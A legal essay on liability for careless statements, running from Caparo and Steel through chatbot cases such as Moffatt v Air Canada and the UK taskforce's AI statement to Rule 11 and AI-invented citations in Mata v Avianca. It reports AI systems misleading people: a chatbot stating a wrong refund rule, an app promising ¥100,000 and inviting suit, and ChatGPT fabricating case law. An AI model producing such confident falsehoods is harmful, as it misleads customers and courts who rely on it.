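Asquith's worry about the mapmaker persisted after *Hedley Byrne*. Lord Reid pointed out in that case that a defective product usually causes one accident, while words can spread to any number of people without the speaker's knowledge. If every reader could sue, a careless sentence might cost its author far more than he could earn or insure against. Courts have responded mainly by limiting who may rely on a statement and for what purpose.

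The facts alleged in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), a House of Lords case, show how much can depend on those restrictions. Fidelity, an electrical manufacturer listed on the London Stock Exchange, announced disappointing profits in May 1984, and by June its shares had fallen from 143p to 63p. Caparo then began buying them, bought more after Fidelity sent its audited accounts to shareholders, and had taken over the company by October. It sued two directors for fraud and the auditors, Touche Ross, for negligence, claiming that the accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million when Fidelity had lost more than £400,000.

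The House of Lords held that the auditors would not owe Caparo a duty even if those allegations were true. A careless speaker is liable to a known recipient who uses the statement for a specific purpose the speaker knew about. The law required an audit so that shareholders could exercise their rights together at the company's general meeting, not to help anybody decide whether to buy shares. Caparo therefore failed both as an outside investor and as an existing shareholder buying more. The auditors might well have foreseen that a bidder would read the accounts, since Fidelity's low share price made a takeover likely, but foreseeing this was not enough.

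This applies Denning's distinction between the mapmaker and Candler's accountants to the profession he had wanted to make liable. Auditors can work with this limit because they can learn a report's purpose before they sign it but cannot know who will later find a copy. The limit also leaves some losses uncompensated. A hostile bidder may be unable to examine the company's books, so the audited accounts may be the best evidence it can get.

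The purpose of the statement helped the claimant in *Smith v Eric S Bush*. Mrs Smith applied to a building society for a loan to buy a modest house. The society hired a firm of surveyors to value it, charged her an inspection fee and gave her a copy of the report, which said the house needed no essential repairs. She bought the house without commissioning her own survey. An earlier owner had removed the chimney breasts, the brickwork that supported the chimneys from below. The surveyor had not checked whether anything still held the chimneys up, and one later fell through the roof.

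The Lords found for Mrs Smith even though she had no contract with the surveyors and the papers she received disclaimed liability to her. The surveyors knew that buyers of such houses commonly relied on the lender's valuation, so her reliance was reasonable and foreseeable. The disclaimer failed under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which lets a business exclude liability for this kind of negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable. Lord Griffiths considered whether the parties had equal bargaining power, whether the buyer could practicably have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the surveyor's task was, and who could better bear the loss. A buyer with little money would have had to pay twice for an inspection of the same house, while the surveyors were doing routine work and could insure against mistakes.

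A disclaimer gives weaker protection than Lord Reid's list suggests. It protected a bank that gave a business a free reference, but not surveyors whose fee came from the buyer and who knew that she would probably have no other report.

In *Steel*, the recipient of a careless statement could easily have checked it. Jane Steel, a Glasgow solicitor, acted for a company that was selling one unit of a business park. Northern Rock, a bank, had lent the company about £1.2 million against three units, and agreed to release that unit in return for £495,000. At five o'clock on the evening before the sale, Steel emailed the bank to say that "the whole loan is being paid off," and attached documents releasing all three units. Nobody had told her that, and she could not later explain why she wrote it. A manager at the bank received her email the next morning, read it and forwarded it a minute later, without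 checking it against the bank's file. The bank signed the documents and eventually lost almost £370,000.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the bank's claim, although Lord Wilson called Steel's mistake "gross carelessness." The bank knew the terms of its own agreement or could have read them at once, so it was unreasonable to rely on the other side's description of them. Steel could reasonably expect the bank to check. Lord Wilson found no case in which a speaker assumed responsibility for a careless statement about a fact wholly within the recipient's knowledge.

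Mrs Smith could also have checked by hiring a surveyor, but buyers like her did not usually spend that money, whereas Northern Rock only had to open its own file. The comparison supports both decisions, though *Steel* is harsh in that it did not divide the loss between the parties. In negligence cases a court can reduce damages to reflect the claimant's share of the blame, but Steel paid nothing because the Supreme Court found that she owed no duty.

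A certificate can make it reasonable for the recipient not to check a fact. Lord Wilson discussed *Allied Finance v Haddow*, a New Zealand case in which a borrower's solicitors certified to the lender that a security over a yacht was binding on their client. They knew that he did not own the yacht and was not going to. A solicitor normally owes the other side no duty of care, but the court held that these solicitors did, because they must have known that the lender would probably rely on the certificate. In *Connell v Odlum*, another New Zealand case, a solicitor certified that he had explained an agreement to his client before she signed it. A judge later found that he had not, and the agreement was void. The court thought it highly arguable that the solicitor owed a duty to her former husband, who had relied on the certificate. The husband had not been in the room and had no practical way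 to check what the solicitor had told her.

### American law and the burden of proof

American courts often start from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which deals with carelessness in obtaining or communicating information for others' business dealings. It applies to people who supply the information in the course of their own business or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest, and it makes them liable for losses caused by justifiable reliance on that information.

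Under section 552, the speaker owes a duty only to the person he means to guide, or to a limited group that he or his client means to reach, and only for the intended transaction or one substantially like it. The section does not separately require that he accepted responsibility. An accountant who knows that a company will show his report to banks to get a loan may therefore be liable to one of them, even if he did not know which banks would see it. Caparo would probably have lost under this rule too, since the auditors did not prepare their report to guide a bidder. Canadian law has its own version of the tort, which a tribunal applied to an airline's chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

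Under both *Hedley Byrne* and section 552, the person who relied on the statement generally has to prove that the speaker was careless. Section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 reversed the burden for some cases. Gerald Gardiner, who argued the agency's case in the House of Lords, had sat on the committee whose report led to the Act, and he was Lord Chancellor when it passed.

Section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 applies when one party's false statement leads another to enter a contract with him and lose money. The speaker is liable as if he had been fraudulent unless he proves that he had reasonable ground to believe the statement, and did believe it, up to the time of the contract. This defense closely follows the one Parliament gave company directors in 1890. The listener does not have to show that the speaker had special skill or assumed responsibility. The section would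 not have helped Hedley Byrne, however, because the agency had no contract with Heller.

*Howard Marine v Ogden* (1978) shows the effect the change in the burden can have. Ogden, a contractor, needed barges to carry excavated clay out to sea. Howard's marine manager told it that two barges could each carry about 1,600 tonnes. He was relying on his memory of Lloyd's Register, the standard reference book on ships, but the Register was wrong. The true figure, 1,055 tonnes, was in the barges' shipping documents, which he had seen but not remembered.

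The three judges in the Court of Appeal could not agree on whether Howard was liable for negligence at common law. Lord Denning thought it was not, because the manager had given an offhand answer in a meeting. Lord Justice Shaw thought it was, and Lord Justice Bridge was doubtful and left the point open. Shaw and Bridge both found for Ogden under the Act, because Howard had the correct figure in its papers and could not prove that its manager had a reasonable ground for preferring the Register.

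## Careless statements by chatbots in Canadian and English law

The judges in *Howard Marine* could ask what the marine manager had read and why he trusted one figure over another. When a company's chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer, a court may have no such person to ask about, because no employee wrote the answer or saw it before the customer did.

### Moffatt's flights to Toronto and back

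Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for travel because of a death in the family. According to the excerpt in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that a passenger who had already traveled could get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

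Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the refund on November 17. In February an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words," pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still got no refund and brought a claim in the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline.

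Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, the Canadian counterpart of the tort in *Hedley Byrne*. He found that Air Canada owed a duty of care because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer, and he did not ask whether it had assumed responsibility for the chatbot's answer.

The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot," but did not explain why. Rivers said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission." The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person. The English barrister Hoyle (2024) pointed out in the email discussion *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that the airline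 put the chatbot on its website to answer customers. That would have given it apparent authority, which means that the law treats someone as speaking for a business because the business presents them that way.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. The case differs from *Steel* because the bank there only had to open its own file, while Moffatt would have found two contradictory statements from the same company, with nothing to show which was right. A cautious customer who noticed the contradiction would have asked the airline, and Moffatt did telephone that day to ask about the size of the discount. There is no evidence that the representative said anything about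 applying for it later.

The finding of carelessness is the least developed part of the decision. Rivers held that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate," but he did not say what reasonable care would have required. Air Canada had not told him what kind of chatbot it used, so he in effect inferred carelessness from an answer that contradicted the airline's own policy. That was fair on the evidence he had, since the airline offered no other explanation, but it leaves open whether an airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly would also be found careless.

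Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and the cost of the same flights at a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way. Based on the fares and taxes listed in the decision, that difference is C$670.88, but Rivers made two ten-dollar errors in addition. He also changed a subtraction that Moffatt had done correctly.

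*Moffatt* is a small-claims ruling, so other courts do not have to follow it. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bind courts in England and Wales, but expects them to reason in much the same way. It is also uncertain whether the case involved AI. Mondaq's *A Word Of Caution* points out that the chatbot may have matched keywords to prewritten replies, one of which was out of date. If so, an employee wrote the outdated reply and another could have corrected it, which makes *Moffatt* an ordinary case about a careless statement on a website. If a language model composed the reply, the airline could have made such an error less likely but could not have proofread the reply in advance.

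Higher courts may get few chances to settle the matter. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care*, an article in a magazine for barristers, suggests that claims over a chatbot's careless statements may be impractical to litigate. It compares the issue with another basic question English courts have left open, whether a theft victim can insist on getting his bicycle back instead of its value in money.

### Whose statement is it?

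English lawyers have tried to answer some of these questions before the cases arrive. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body backed by the Ministry of Justice, publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology. On July 7, 2026, it published the final version of its legal statement on AI, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* deals with unintentional harm. The statement has no legal force, but Whittaker, who sat on the expert group behind it, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets and digital securities.

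The taskforce starts from the rule that an AI is not a legal person and so cannot be sued. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that this also rules out vicarious liability for what a chatbot does. An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' wrongs only if the employees are liable themselves, and a chatbot cannot be. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. A hospital also has a duty to its patients that it cannot delegate, so it may have to pay for harm from a faulty diagnostic tool even if it chose and used the tool with care.

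A claim over a false answer therefore needs a person who made the statement, had it made on his behalf, or adopted it as his own, according to A&O Shearman's summary, *AI liability*. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that there is no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement on a person's behalf. The taskforce expects the result to depend largely on how a business presents its chatbot. If the business lets customers think that the chatbot speaks with its authority, or implies that the answers are true, a court will probably treat the answers as the business's own. A chatbot on a company's website would usually meet that test. The company that built the underlying model is unlikely to be making a statement to the customer.

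Whether a person adopts a chatbot's statement depends on what they do with it. Suppose a letting agent asks a chatbot whether a flat has a parking permit, then copies the answer into an email to a tenant under her own name. The tenant has no reason to think the statement comes from anyone else, and the agent has made it her own.

A German court has since reached a result like Rivers's. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for commercial misrepresentations by its website's chatbot. The court rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party.

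For defamation, the taskforce uses a separate test of whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Someone who reviews AI output before it is published is more likely to meet this test. This may give businesses some incentive not to review it, but that incentive is reduced because a business that deliberately uses AI to publish statements to the public is also more likely to count as a publisher, whether or not anyone reads them first.

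### Passing on labeled output

The taskforce is more lenient toward a person who only passes on AI output. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* summarizes its view that someone who presents information as AI output, and has no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. If the letting agent had written, "I asked a chatbot and this is what came back; I haven't checked it," she would have made a true statement about the source of the answer and no statement about the permit.

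This is Lord Halsbury's argument about directors who quote an engineer. The taskforce's position also allows for Bramwell's reply that quoting an expert implies some confidence in him. A company that labels its chatbot's answers as AI-generated and makes clear that nobody reviews them is less likely to be responsible for each answer. But as A&O Shearman notes, the company may still imply something about how it developed and tested the chatbot, or about the chatbot's accuracy, and could be liable if that is false.

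It is less clear how far a label protects a business that uses a chatbot to describe its own terms. The label could work, as Heller's disclaimer did, or fail, as the surveyors' did in *Smith v Eric S Bush*, which seems the closer case. An airline knows its refund rules and its customers do not, so if it offers the chatbot as the place to ask about them, small print under the answer should give it little protection.

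### Deceit without a human speaker

Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, argues that autonomous AI challenges misrepresentation law's traditional reliance on human intention. According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), deceit could arise if the developer or user intended the AI to produce the false output, or "was reckless about whether it was true or false." In either case, the developer or user must also have intended someone to believe it. According to A&O Shearman, nobody needs to have read the particular output, but a person must have been sufficiently involved in setting the AI's parameters or objectives, or in deploying it.

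Suppose an airline's managers learn that their chatbot often invents refund rights, and they leave it running because the invented rights sell tickets. Even though they never see the answer a particular passenger receives, they are reckless in the sense of *Derry v Peek* because they do not care whether it is true. If they wrongly believe their engineers have fixed the problem, they may be negligent but are not fraudulent.

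It is harder to say whether a company commits fraud when its managers have never considered how often its chatbot is wrong. They hold no belief about any particular answer, and under *Derry* a false statement made without belief in its truth is fraudulent. Applied literally, that rule would make every wrong answer from an unsupervised chatbot fraudulent. The taskforce's requirement of human knowledge or recklessness avoids that result, and an honest belief that the chatbot is generally reliable ought to be a defense. A company that never considered the question lacks even that belief, and seems much closer to Herschell's speaker who asserts something without believing it.

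### Checking the system and checking the answer

For negligence, the taskforce focuses on the human decisions that allowed the false answer, made in what Slaughter and May call "design, testing and deployment," rather than on the answer itself. An airline might have to connect its chatbot to the current fare rules, test it on questions that grieving passengers are likely to ask, and keep it away from subjects on which it often fails. Supervision after release also matters. Freshfields report that liability for an AI's autonomous acts will depend partly on how closely the company supervised it and how closely it should have.

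Professionals have a more demanding duty. The taskforce thinks they are likely to be negligent if they use an untested system without investigating it first, or fail to oversee its output. But users cannot always catch the errors. The developer of a tool that reads medical scans may owe a duty too, if it should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful mistakes that radiologists would find hard to detect.

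A claim is harder to prove when it depends on fault in the system, because the customer has to show that the company was careless in building, testing or supervising the chatbot, and that better work would have prevented the wrong answer. The company holds most of the evidence. The Law Gazette reports that the statement accepts that "liability gaps" may emerge over causation. English courts can help by drawing inferences against a defendant that failed to keep relevant records. Rivers did something similar when he accepted Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare after Air Canada gave no evidence of what it would have been.

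A Chinese court has applied a standard of this kind to a general-purpose AI app. According to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*, a user asked the app about university admissions in June 2025 and got the wrong address for a campus. The app then repeated the error, promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and invited him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued and lost in January 2026. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI cannot act as its agent. The company had to warn users clearly that answers might be wrong and take reasonable technical measures to make them accurate, but it did not guarantee their accuracy.

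Suppose an airline's tests find one error in every 500 chatbot answers, and a court accepts that as reasonable under this standard. A passenger who gets a wrong answer then has no claim in negligence, even if the airline could have caught that mistake at almost no cost. Legal 500's list of unsettled questions includes how much oversight is reasonable and how often a business should test and audit its chatbot's output.

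A court can ask what a human speaker did to check his statement. A court that follows the taskforce would ask this about a chatbot's answer only indirectly, by treating the lack of an automatic check on each answer as a design fault. That argument would be strong on facts like those in Moffatt, where the chatbot's answer linked to the page that contradicted it.

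## What a lawyer certifies under Federal Rule 11

In civil cases in the American federal courts, *Rule 11. Signing Pleadings, Motions, and Other Papers* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign each complaint, motion or similar paper in her own name. A litigant without a lawyer signs personally. The signer certifies that she has looked into the contents, though she usually doesn't have to swear that they are true. The rule doesn't cover discovery, the stage in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, because discovery papers have their own certification.

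### The four certifications

A lawyer or unrepresented litigant certifies a paper by signing it, filing it, submitting it or later advocating what it contains. She certifies that:

1. she is not using the paper for an improper purpose, such as harassing an opponent or running up his costs;
2. existing law supports her legal arguments, or she has a nonfrivolous argument for changing it;
3. evidence supports her factual claims or, where she specifically identifies a claim as one that still needs support, will probably do so after further investigation;
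4. the evidence justifies her denials of the other side's claims or, where she identifies them as such, she reasonably bases them on belief or a lack of information.

The lawyer certifies all this to the best of her knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances." If she checks properly and is still wrong, she has complied, but honest belief alone isn't enough. In *Derry v Peek*, Moore, the tramway director who trusted what he had understood from the solicitors, won because he believed it. Under Rule 11, a judge would also ask what he had done to check it.

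The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, which drafts amendments for the Supreme Court to adopt, explained in 1993 that a signer needs only enough evidence on a disputed fact to stop a judge from deciding it against her without a trial. She does not certify that she will win on that fact.

The exception for claims "specifically so identified" helps people whose opponents hold the evidence. For example, a tenant who fell ill from carbon monoxide might want to sue his landlord. His lawyer has an engineer's report that the boiler leaked, so she can state that as a fact. She also thinks the landlord knew about the leak, because a neighbor remembers complaining, but the proof would be in the landlord's emails. She can allege that the landlord knew if she identifies this as a claim that discovery will probably support. She must still make a reasonable inquiry first, which here would surely include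 talking to the neighbor. The committee wrote that the exception is "not a license" to make claims without any factual basis. If the emails show that nobody told the landlord, she has to stop pressing the claim, although she need not formally amend the complaint.

Rule 11 is stricter than Lord Reid's approach in *Hedley Byrne*, which would have allowed a qualified answer. A trustee could protect himself by admitting that he hadn't looked at the deed, but a lawyer can't file an allegation with a note that she hasn't checked it, because such a note covers only the part of the investigation that she could not reasonably finish before filing.

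Defendants have similar latitude. A defendant may deny an allegation if he has investigated and still has no information about it, or if he reasonably doubts the only witness. He may not deny an allegation he knows to be true.

A lawyer can violate Rule 11 by continuing to advocate a paper that was sound when she filed it. If she insists on a claim at a pretrial conference, a judge can evaluate her conduct based on what she knows by then. The rule does not cover a point she raises for the first time in oral argument, since she may have had no time to study it.

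### From good ground to reasonable inquiry

Justice Kennedy, dissenting in a 1991 case about Rule 11, traced the practice of lawyers signing for their clients' claims in the English courts of equity back at least to Sir Thomas More's time as Chancellor. The original Rule 11 took effect in 1938 and required a lawyer to certify that to the best of his knowledge there was "good ground to support" the pleading and that he was not filing it for delay. A judge could strike a pleading as "sham and false," and a lawyer who willfully broke the rule could face discipline.

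Rule 11 had little effect in its first forty years. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Harboring No Hallucinations* that judges applied a subjective test of bad faith and rarely imposed sanctions. The Advisory Committee found that lawyers and judges were confused about when to strike a pleading, what conduct to expect from the signer and which penalties were available. Judges were also reluctant to punish lawyers, and opposing lawyers were slow to request sanctions.

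The 1983 amendments were a response to these failures and to a widespread belief that frivolous lawsuits were increasing. The signer now had to make a "reasonable inquiry" into both the facts and the law, and certify that the paper was "well grounded in fact." The committee removed the willfulness requirement and called the new standard more stringent than the old good-faith test. Judges who found a violation now had to impose a sanction, which could include the opponent's legal fees.

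Parliament had made the opposite choice for company prospectuses in 1890, when it relied on courts to find a duty of inquiry in the phrase "reasonable grounds." The American federal courts had a "good ground" rule for 45 years and mostly used it to ask whether the lawyer had acted in good faith, which gives some reason to doubt that courts can always supply a duty of inquiry themselves.

### What makes an inquiry reasonable

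The committee did not prescribe a set of steps. In its 1983 notes to the Rules of Civil Procedure, it told judges to avoid hindsight and to ask what was reasonable to believe when the signer submitted the paper. It listed factors that might matter:

- how much time the signer had to investigate;
- whether she had to rely on her client for the facts;
- whether the paper rested on a plausible view of the law;
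- whether she depended on another lawyer, such as the one who referred the case to her.

A lawyer who relies on another lawyer still bears the duty himself. In *Pavelic & LeFlore* (1989), the Supreme Court called the signer's responsibility personal and "nondelegable," and held that a signer vouches for having applied his own judgment. These statements are consistent if a signer may take facts from a colleague but must decide for himself whether they are good enough.

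When a lawyer relies on her client for facts, their conversations are usually confidential. The committee did not require her to disclose them to justify her signature. A judge can examine such material in private, but may otherwise have to assess the inquiry without seeing the most important part of it.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx Corp.* (1990) concerned a claim much broader than the inquiry behind it. The law firm Cooter & Gell represented Danik, which owned some discount menswear stores around Washington. In November 1983 the firm filed a complaint accusing the clothing company Hartmarx and two of its subsidiaries of a nationwide conspiracy to fix prices and eliminate competition, partly by appointing exclusive retailers.

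When Hartmarx asked for sanctions, the firm described its research in three affidavits. The research consisted essentially of telephone calls to salespeople at men's clothing stores in New York, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington. From their answers, the firm inferred that only one store in each major American city sold Hart, Schaffner & Marx suits. It had done no such research on Hickey-Freeman, the other brand in the complaint. The calls might have justified a suspicion about one brand in four eastern cities, but the firm had certified a claim about both brands nationwide. The trial judge found the inquiry grossly inadequate and ordered the firm to pay $21,452.52 and Danik to pay $10,701.26.

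Danik had dropped the complaint in 1984, and the firm argued that the judge could no longer punish anyone for it. Eight of the nine justices disagreed, holding that the central purpose of Rule 11 is to deter baseless filings and that the firm had completed the violation when it filed the complaint. Hartmarx and the court had spent time on the case before Danik withdrew it. The justices reasoned that if withdrawal canceled a violation, litigants would lose their incentive to "stop, think and investigate more carefully" before filing.

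The firm also wanted the appeals court to decide for itself whether the inquiry had been reasonable. The U.S. Supreme Court held instead that appeals courts should review every part of a Rule 11 ruling for abuse of discretion, upholding it unless the trial judge got the law wrong or clearly misjudged the evidence. The Court compared reasonable inquiry to negligence, which also depends on the circumstances. For example, a few telephone calls may be enough for a lawyer with only days left to sue, but too little for one with months to prepare. The trial judge is in the best position to weigh these circumstances because she knows the litigants and the habits of local lawyers.

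Deferring to the trial judge is a sensible way to divide the work between courts, but it gives lawyers less guidance because the appeals court seldom has to say exactly how much checking was enough. An appeals court may also uphold two trial judges who reached opposite conclusions about similar inquiries.

### An hour of telephone calls

Business Guides published directories for retail trades and planted small errors in them, such as two swapped digits in a zip code. It called these errors "seeds" and treated their appearance in a competitor's directory as evidence of copying. On October 31, 1986, it sued Chromatic, a one-man company in a California garage, and asked for an emergency order against it. Business Guides' president signed the application. Supporting affidavits stated that Chromatic's directory contained ten seeds. One affidavit listed the ten entries but did not identify the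 error in each.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991), the judge's law clerk telephoned the company's lawyers three days before the hearing and asked what was wrong with each entry. The lawyers then asked their client, apparently for the first time. Michael Lambe, the company's research director, checked the entries, and the lawyers withdrew three of the ten allegations. That made the judge suspicious. His clerk spent an hour calling the businesses in the entries and learned that nine of the ten entries contained no errors.

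Lambe did not know about these calls. On the morning of the hearing he crossed out a fourth entry and signed an affidavit about the other six, at least five of which were also correct.

Business Guides and its lawyers first told a magistrate that the errors were a coincidence, and only later found the cause. The company normally planted its seeds before publication, but this time an employee had drawn up the list afterward by comparing the printed directory with businesses' completed questionnaires. Wherever the two differed, she assumed that the questionnaire was right. In many cases, the business had made a mistake on its questionnaire and a proofreader had corrected it. Chromatic's entries matched the directory because both were correct. The tenth entry did describe a business that did not exist, but Business Guides had sent that entry to Chromatic on a questionnaire, and did not deny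 doing so.

The judge dismissed the lawsuit and ordered Business Guides to pay Chromatic's expenses of $13,865.66. He wrote that the company could have avoided the whole episode by spending an hour on the telephone, as his clerk had done.

The magistrate treated the lawyers more gently than their client. He excused them for the original application because an experienced company had led them to believe it was urgent. He did not excuse them for continuing after a few minutes' checking had ruled out three of the ten allegations, a warning that made further reliance on the client unreasonable. Excusing the original application seems generous. The lawyers were alleging that Chromatic had copied deliberate errors, and even in a hurry they could have asked what the errors were.

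In Business Guides, the Court held by five votes to four that any party who signed a filing had to make a reasonable inquiry, even if she had a lawyer. The 1983 rule applied to the signature of "an attorney or party," and the majority rejected the company's argument that a client with a lawyer should face sanctions only for bad faith. The standard was objective but flexible, so a court could expect less legal research from a client than from a lawyer. But clients often know more about the facts. If only lawyers owed the duty, a careless client could give false information to a hurried lawyer and neither would be held responsible.

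Justice Kennedy objected that the majority had created a new civil wrong of "negligent prosecution." State law generally allows a person to claim damages for a baseless lawsuit only if the other side acted with malice or an improper purpose. He thought the risk of sanctions would discourage people with good claims, especially those who needed an emergency order and had little time to investigate. He also doubted that the ruling would make clients more careful, since most of those who signed voluntarily would not know they were certifying anything.

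His last argument is strong for an ordinary client but weak for Business Guides, which had been bringing copyright cases since 1948. The majority had good reason to give weight to the company's signatures, because Business Guides had filed its affidavits under seal and the judge had to assess them without hearing from Chromatic.

### Did the rule discourage valid claims?

Kennedy's worry about good claims was already a common complaint about the 1983 rule. Critics argued that lawyers would avoid reasonable but unusual cases for fear of paying the other side's fees. They were most concerned about civil rights cases, where a plaintiff may need to ask a court to extend the law.

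The Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) contains the best evidence from the time. The Center, the research agency of the federal courts, searched the dockets of 55,328 cases in five districts. It found Rule 11 motions or orders in 980 and, after allowing for cases still open, estimated that Rule 11 would come up in 2% to 3% of cases. Judges imposed sanctions in 20% to 31% of their rulings, depending on the district. They usually ordered a payment to the opponent, with a median between $1,000 and $3,776 and a maximum of $50,000.

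The burden fell more heavily on plaintiffs. They and their lawyers were the targets of 52% to 72% of the motions and orders. When judges ruled on these, they imposed sanctions on the plaintiff's side 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 5% to 23% for the defendant's side. This may be partly because a plaintiff had to certify from the start that her claim was well grounded, while a defendant could deny it by stating that he lacked information.

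Rule 11 disputes were also more frequent in civil rights cases than in most others. But judges sanctioned civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers, and their lawyers, in 7% to 26% of the rulings about them, compared with 22% to 33% for all other litigants and cases. These figures give little support to the accusation that judges were singling out civil rights lawyers.

The Center's findings cannot show whether the rule discouraged valid claims, because a lawyer who decides not to sue leaves no case file to count. Some of its other findings suggest that lawyers had reason to be cautious. The most common reason for sanctions in civil rights cases was inadequate legal inquiry, which is a risk for anyone with a new legal theory. Between 1984 and 1989, appeals courts reversed 69 sanctions orders in published opinions. In about 13 of them, the court held that the sanctioned claim or defense was correct.

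Lawyers also could not easily predict whether they would be sanctioned. One judge in Arizona imposed sanctions in none of his Rule 11 rulings, while another did so in 57%. The numbers of rulings were small and the researchers did not establish why the judges differed, but a lawyer appearing before them would still have had to allow for the difference.

Of the 452 judges who answered a question about the rule's costs and benefits, 72% thought the benefits justified the time it took, and most wanted to keep the rule as it was. But most also considered groundless litigation only a small problem in their own courts, which weakens the case for mandatory sanctions.

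### The 1993 compromise

The Advisory Committee concluded that the criticism was often exaggerated but "not without some merit." It kept the duty of reasonable inquiry and changed much of the rest of the rule.

| | 1938 | 1983 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | "Good ground" for the pleading | "Well grounded in fact" after reasonable inquiry | Evidence now, or probably later if the signer identifies the claim |
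| Standard | Subjective | Objective | Objective, although some courts require bad faith when a judge acts unprompted |
| Sanctions | Discipline for willful violations | Mandatory | At the judge's discretion, and no more than deterrence requires |
| Chance to withdraw | None in the rule | None in the rule | 21 days after an opponent serves a motion |
| Later conduct | Not mentioned | Focus on the time of signing | No pressing a claim after learning that it has no support |

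The committee meant the exception for identified claims to put plaintiffs on a more equal footing with defendants. It also wanted to reduce lawyers' incentive to use Rule 11 to recover fees. Under the 1993 version, a fine ordinarily goes to the court, and a judge can order payment to an opponent only if the opponent made a motion and the payment is warranted for deterrence.

The largest change to enforcement is the safe harbor, which gives the signer a chance to withdraw a claim. An opponent who wants sanctions must serve his motion on the signer and wait 21 days before filing it. If she withdraws or corrects the claim in that time, he can't file the motion. The committee explained that under the 1983 rule people had kept doubtful claims because giving one up might look like an admission that they should never have made it.

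This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *Cooter & Gell*. A lawyer who files first and checks later can now avoid an opponent's motion by withdrawing or correcting the filing in time, an escape the Court had refused to allow three years earlier. The committee traded some of the incentive to check before filing for a stronger incentive to correct mistakes afterward. That trade is reasonable when the opponent can spot the error quickly and cheaply. It works less well when only the signer is likely to notice the error, because she has little reason to expect a motion.

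A judge who notices a problem herself can order the signer to explain it, and the safe harbor does not apply. But she can't impose a fine this way if the parties settled or dropped the case before she issued the order.

The 1993 wording also undid part of *Business Guides*. Justice O'Connor had written for the majority that the company could escape sanctions only if the Court read "attorney or party" to mean "attorney or unrepresented party," a reading she considered unnatural. The rule now contains those words. On its face, a client with a lawyer no longer certifies anything by signing, though a judge can still sanction a client who is responsible for a violation. The lesson about the telephone calls still applies to everyone who does certify.

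One disagreement about the present rule is whether judges acting on their own initiative can sanction signers who were honest but careless. The committee remarked that judges would ordinarily act on their own initiative only in situations "akin to a contempt of court." Rodriguez explains that several appeals courts have read this as requiring a higher degree of fault in such cases, and some courts require bad faith. One argument for that reading is that signers in these cases have no safe harbor. But the rule contains only one standard of inquiry, and Rodriguez is right that the text offers little support for a second. Where courts require bad faith, a judge who discovers that a lawyer checked nothing may be unable to sanction him because he believed what he filed. Some lawyers who unknowingly cited cases invented by AI have avoided sanctions on this ground.

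## Court filings with citations invented by AI

American lawyers cite earlier decisions by name, volume and page so that a reader can find the exact passage. A chatbot can produce a citation in this form for a decision that does not exist. These invented citations, known as hallucinations, are easy to expose because anyone who looks one up finds a different case or nothing.

### Mata and Park

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) brought the problem to national attention. The airline argued that Mata had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air carriers' liability. His lawyers used ChatGPT to draft their reply and didn't verify the citations. Rodriguez counts nine invented cases in *Mata*, while Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, counts seven. When the judge asked for copies, the lawyers produced excerpts from the supposed opinions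 that named real judges. The judge sanctioned the lawyers for failing to confirm their authorities and for obscuring where the cases had come from.

Mata also lost the chance to make a real argument that the two-year limit could be paused. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, had not decided the question, and some other countries that signed the treaty had recognized exceptions. The judge dismissed his claim as too late.

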